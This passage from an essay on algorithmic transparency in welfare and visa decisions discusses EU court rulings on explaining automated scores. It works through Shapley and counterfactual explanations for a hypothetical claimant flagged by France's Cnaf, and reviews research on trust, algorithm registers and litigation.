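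An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency should have disclosed to a woman it had scored. The expert said it should have given her her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have had to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

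In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an explanation must let a person understand which of her data the agency used and how, so that she can contest the result. Neither "a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the method does not excuse the agency from giving such an explanation. The Court suggested that one acceptable approach is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

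The ruling gives little support for keeping formulas secret. The Court said that a formula alone does not fulfil the duty to explain, but a lawyer or an expert may still find it useful. With the real formula and the customer's data, an expert could have recalculated her score and discovered that the agency's account was wrong. Busuioc and colleagues worry that authorities will treat explanations as a substitute for opening the system itself. An agency that claims a trade secret must now at least show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

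Claire can rely on this ruling only if her score counts as an automated decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the Court's test for credit scores since 2023 has been whether the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. How strongly French inspectors draw on theirs is disputed. The EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for high-risk AI systems, and a logistic regression like Cnaf's may not count as an AI system.

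### Two explanations of Claire's score

If Cnaf had to explain Claire's score anyway, it could work out how much each input contributed, or look for the smallest change to her file that would have spared her the check.

In the earlier example, a household without a wage supplement or an adult child scored 10 percent, and Claire scored 31 percent. To explain the difference, the office has to divide 21 percentage points between the supplement and her son. The answer depends on which it counts first. Adding the supplement raises the score from 10 to 23.1 percent, and adding the son then raises it to 31.0. If the office counts the son first, he adds 4.3 points and the supplement adds 16.7. A popular solution from game theory, the Shapley value, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

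| Input | Odds ratio | Points if counted first | Points if counted second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage supplement | 2.7 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| Son over 19 at home | 1.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

By this calculation, the supplement accounts for about 71 percent of the difference. Two inputs have only two possible orders, but 17 have more than 350 trillion, so software has to take shortcuts. With logistic regression, an official can avoid the problem by using the logarithms of the odds ratios, 0.99 and 0.41, which add up and also attribute 71 percent to the supplement.

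To find the smallest change that would have spared Claire a check, the office also needs a threshold. Suppose that in Claire's month it checked every household that scored above 25 percent. Her score would have been 23.1 percent if her son had lived elsewhere and 14.3 percent if she had received no supplement. Both are below the threshold, but her son's absence would have changed her score less. The office could therefore tell her that it would not have checked her if her son had lived elsewhere.

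Claire has two correct explanations that emphasize different facts, and an office that expects a complaint could send her whichever is easier to defend. It is also odd to call a son leaving home the "smallest" change, so somebody has to decide what counts as a small change in a person's life.

The second explanation also depends on staffing. If the office had the inspectors to go down to 20 percent, the son's absence would no longer have been enough, and the explanation would have been the supplement instead. At 12 percent, neither change alone would have been enough. French offices have no fixed threshold, so they could give this kind of explanation only if they recorded how far down the list they went each month.

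### How a correct explanation can mislead

The contributions depend on which household the office compares Claire's with. Her score is 8 points higher than that of a household that receives the same supplement but has no adult child, and her son accounts for the whole difference. Unless the letter describes the comparison household, she can't interpret the percentages.

An explanation can also change while the score stays the same. A model with the two odds ratios swapped would still give Claire 31 percent, but her son would be the main reason. If few households had only one of the two characteristics, both models would be about equally accurate. Singh and Castillo's prison models in Catalonia differed from one another in much the same way.

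A minor correction to a file could also change the main reason for a check. The full odds ratio of 2.7 applies to an average supplement of 251 euros a month but not to one of 249 euros.

For tree models like Rotterdam's, one common way to explain a person's score is to make many random variations of their file, have the model score them, and fit a simple formula to the results. Repeating this with different random variations can produce a different list of reasons for the same score. As in the Rotterdam experiment, some variations also describe people who could hardly exist.

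For Claire, the plain list of inputs may be more useful than either kind of explanation. If the office has recorded an average supplement of 270 euros and her bank statements show 230, she can find an error that no one else was likely to notice, without knowing how much each input contributed to the result.

### Does an explanation make people trust the system?

Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compares how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affect people's trust. One experimental scenario was a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the decision had a stronger effect on trust than making the algorithm accessible. Some of the added trust extended to the human official, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

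Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study and confirmed that explanations raise trust, but found that access mattered too. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Publishing code may therefore increase public trust, and how much probably depends on the country and the kind of decision.

Two newer experiments make the link between trust and understanding look weaker. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) studied systems that give people recommendations when they use police services online. In the second experiment, with 1,005 participants, they tested explanations that tell people how to get the result they want. They concluded that any kind of explanation raised trust, perhaps because people appreciate the government's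 effort.

This finding is worrying for anyone who wants explanations to expose bad systems. Town C's score is no better than a random draw, yet the town could write to every household it flags, "We selected you because you moved last year." The sentence would be true and easy to understand, and people might trust the town more for sending it. A government can reasonably want trust, but trust is a poor measure of whether citizens have learned anything.

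The people most affected may also react differently from the general public. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when rewarded for realistic guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic objection.

### Guessing at the rules for a Canadian visa

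Canada's triage of visitor visa applications shows how people respond to disclosure outside an experiment. The immigration department has published an impact assessment of the system and a review by the National Research Council, which called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". The reviewers recommended trying more complex models as well, but the department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain.

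In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with more than 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. In the roughly 5 percent of posts that concerned visitor visas, applicants compared bank balances, family ties and waiting times to work out what officials wanted. One poster described a friend who had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover. The refusal letter cited insufficient finances, and the poster asked whether this was not enough.

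Das and colleagues conclude that the department's transparency does not reach applicants. That seems right, but a better explanation of the algorithm would not have helped this traveller much. According to the assessment, the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone, and the officers who refuse people don't see its rules. The decision tree could show why an application missed automatic approval, but only the officer could explain why the 1,500 dollars was a problem. A government that concentrates on explaining its model may neglect its ordinary duty to give reasons for its decisions.

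### Journalists, associations and one lawyer

Supporters of publication can reply that it hardly matters whether lay people read the material, because journalists, associations and lawyers read it for them. Few figures seem to exist on how many citizens open a register or a code repository, but the record of who asks for disclosure largely supports this reply. La Quadrature du Net obtained Cnaf's old formulas, Civio spent almost seven years seeking disclosure of BOSCO, and Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model file. Individual citizens barely appear in that record. Ducros and colleagues found only two relevant French judgments on access to source code in more than two years.

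If experts are the real audience, registers should serve them better. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, review research in which Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups found the entries of limited use. Only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The standard form also has no separate field for training data, where Town C would be most likely to mention its tip-offs. The research did find that completing the form made officials consider whether a system was justified and lawful. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) warns that a register may be one more administrative burden for citizens.

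The reply also assumes there are enough experts. In 90 percent of the 163 French cases, the claimant had the same lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, who had studied internet law before specializing in welfare. He acknowledges that he raised the argument because of his interest in digital law. If he had specialized in planning permission instead, French judges might hardly have considered how the right applies to benefits. In about 40 percent of the cases, the court annulled the decision at least partly on other grounds, so those claimants had little reason to keep fighting over the algorithm. Claimants who lost found it hard to get legal aid for a further challenge. The lower courts' reasoning has therefore gone almost unchallenged.

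Even experts often get nothing. In 2023 the same research group requested information about 14 algorithms, ranging from a metro turnstile to a system that estimates the risk of tax fraud. It received six substantive replies, five of them refusals. Only Pôle emploi, the public employment agency, sent source code, for a program that prioritizes jobseekers' emails. The researchers also wanted to study CADA's opinions on source code, but CADA could not supply the full set. One of them filed a complaint about this with CADA itself, which found that it lacked both the software and the staff to anonymize the opinions. It gave itself a year to do so and missed the deadline.

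More lawyers and journalists would help with all this, but they could not see Claire's file. An association can discover that the formula gives high scores to people with a wage supplement, but not that the office has recorded hers incorrectly. Claire can find the wrong figure but may not know that it affects her score. As the CJEU pointed out, people's right to see their own data is separate from the right to an explanation, and it extends to a profile an organization has created about them. Unless a French law restricts that right, Claire can request her inputs and her score even if the score is not a decision. An association could turn Cnaf's published program into an online calculator, where she could enter her figures, correct the wrong one and see whether her score falls.
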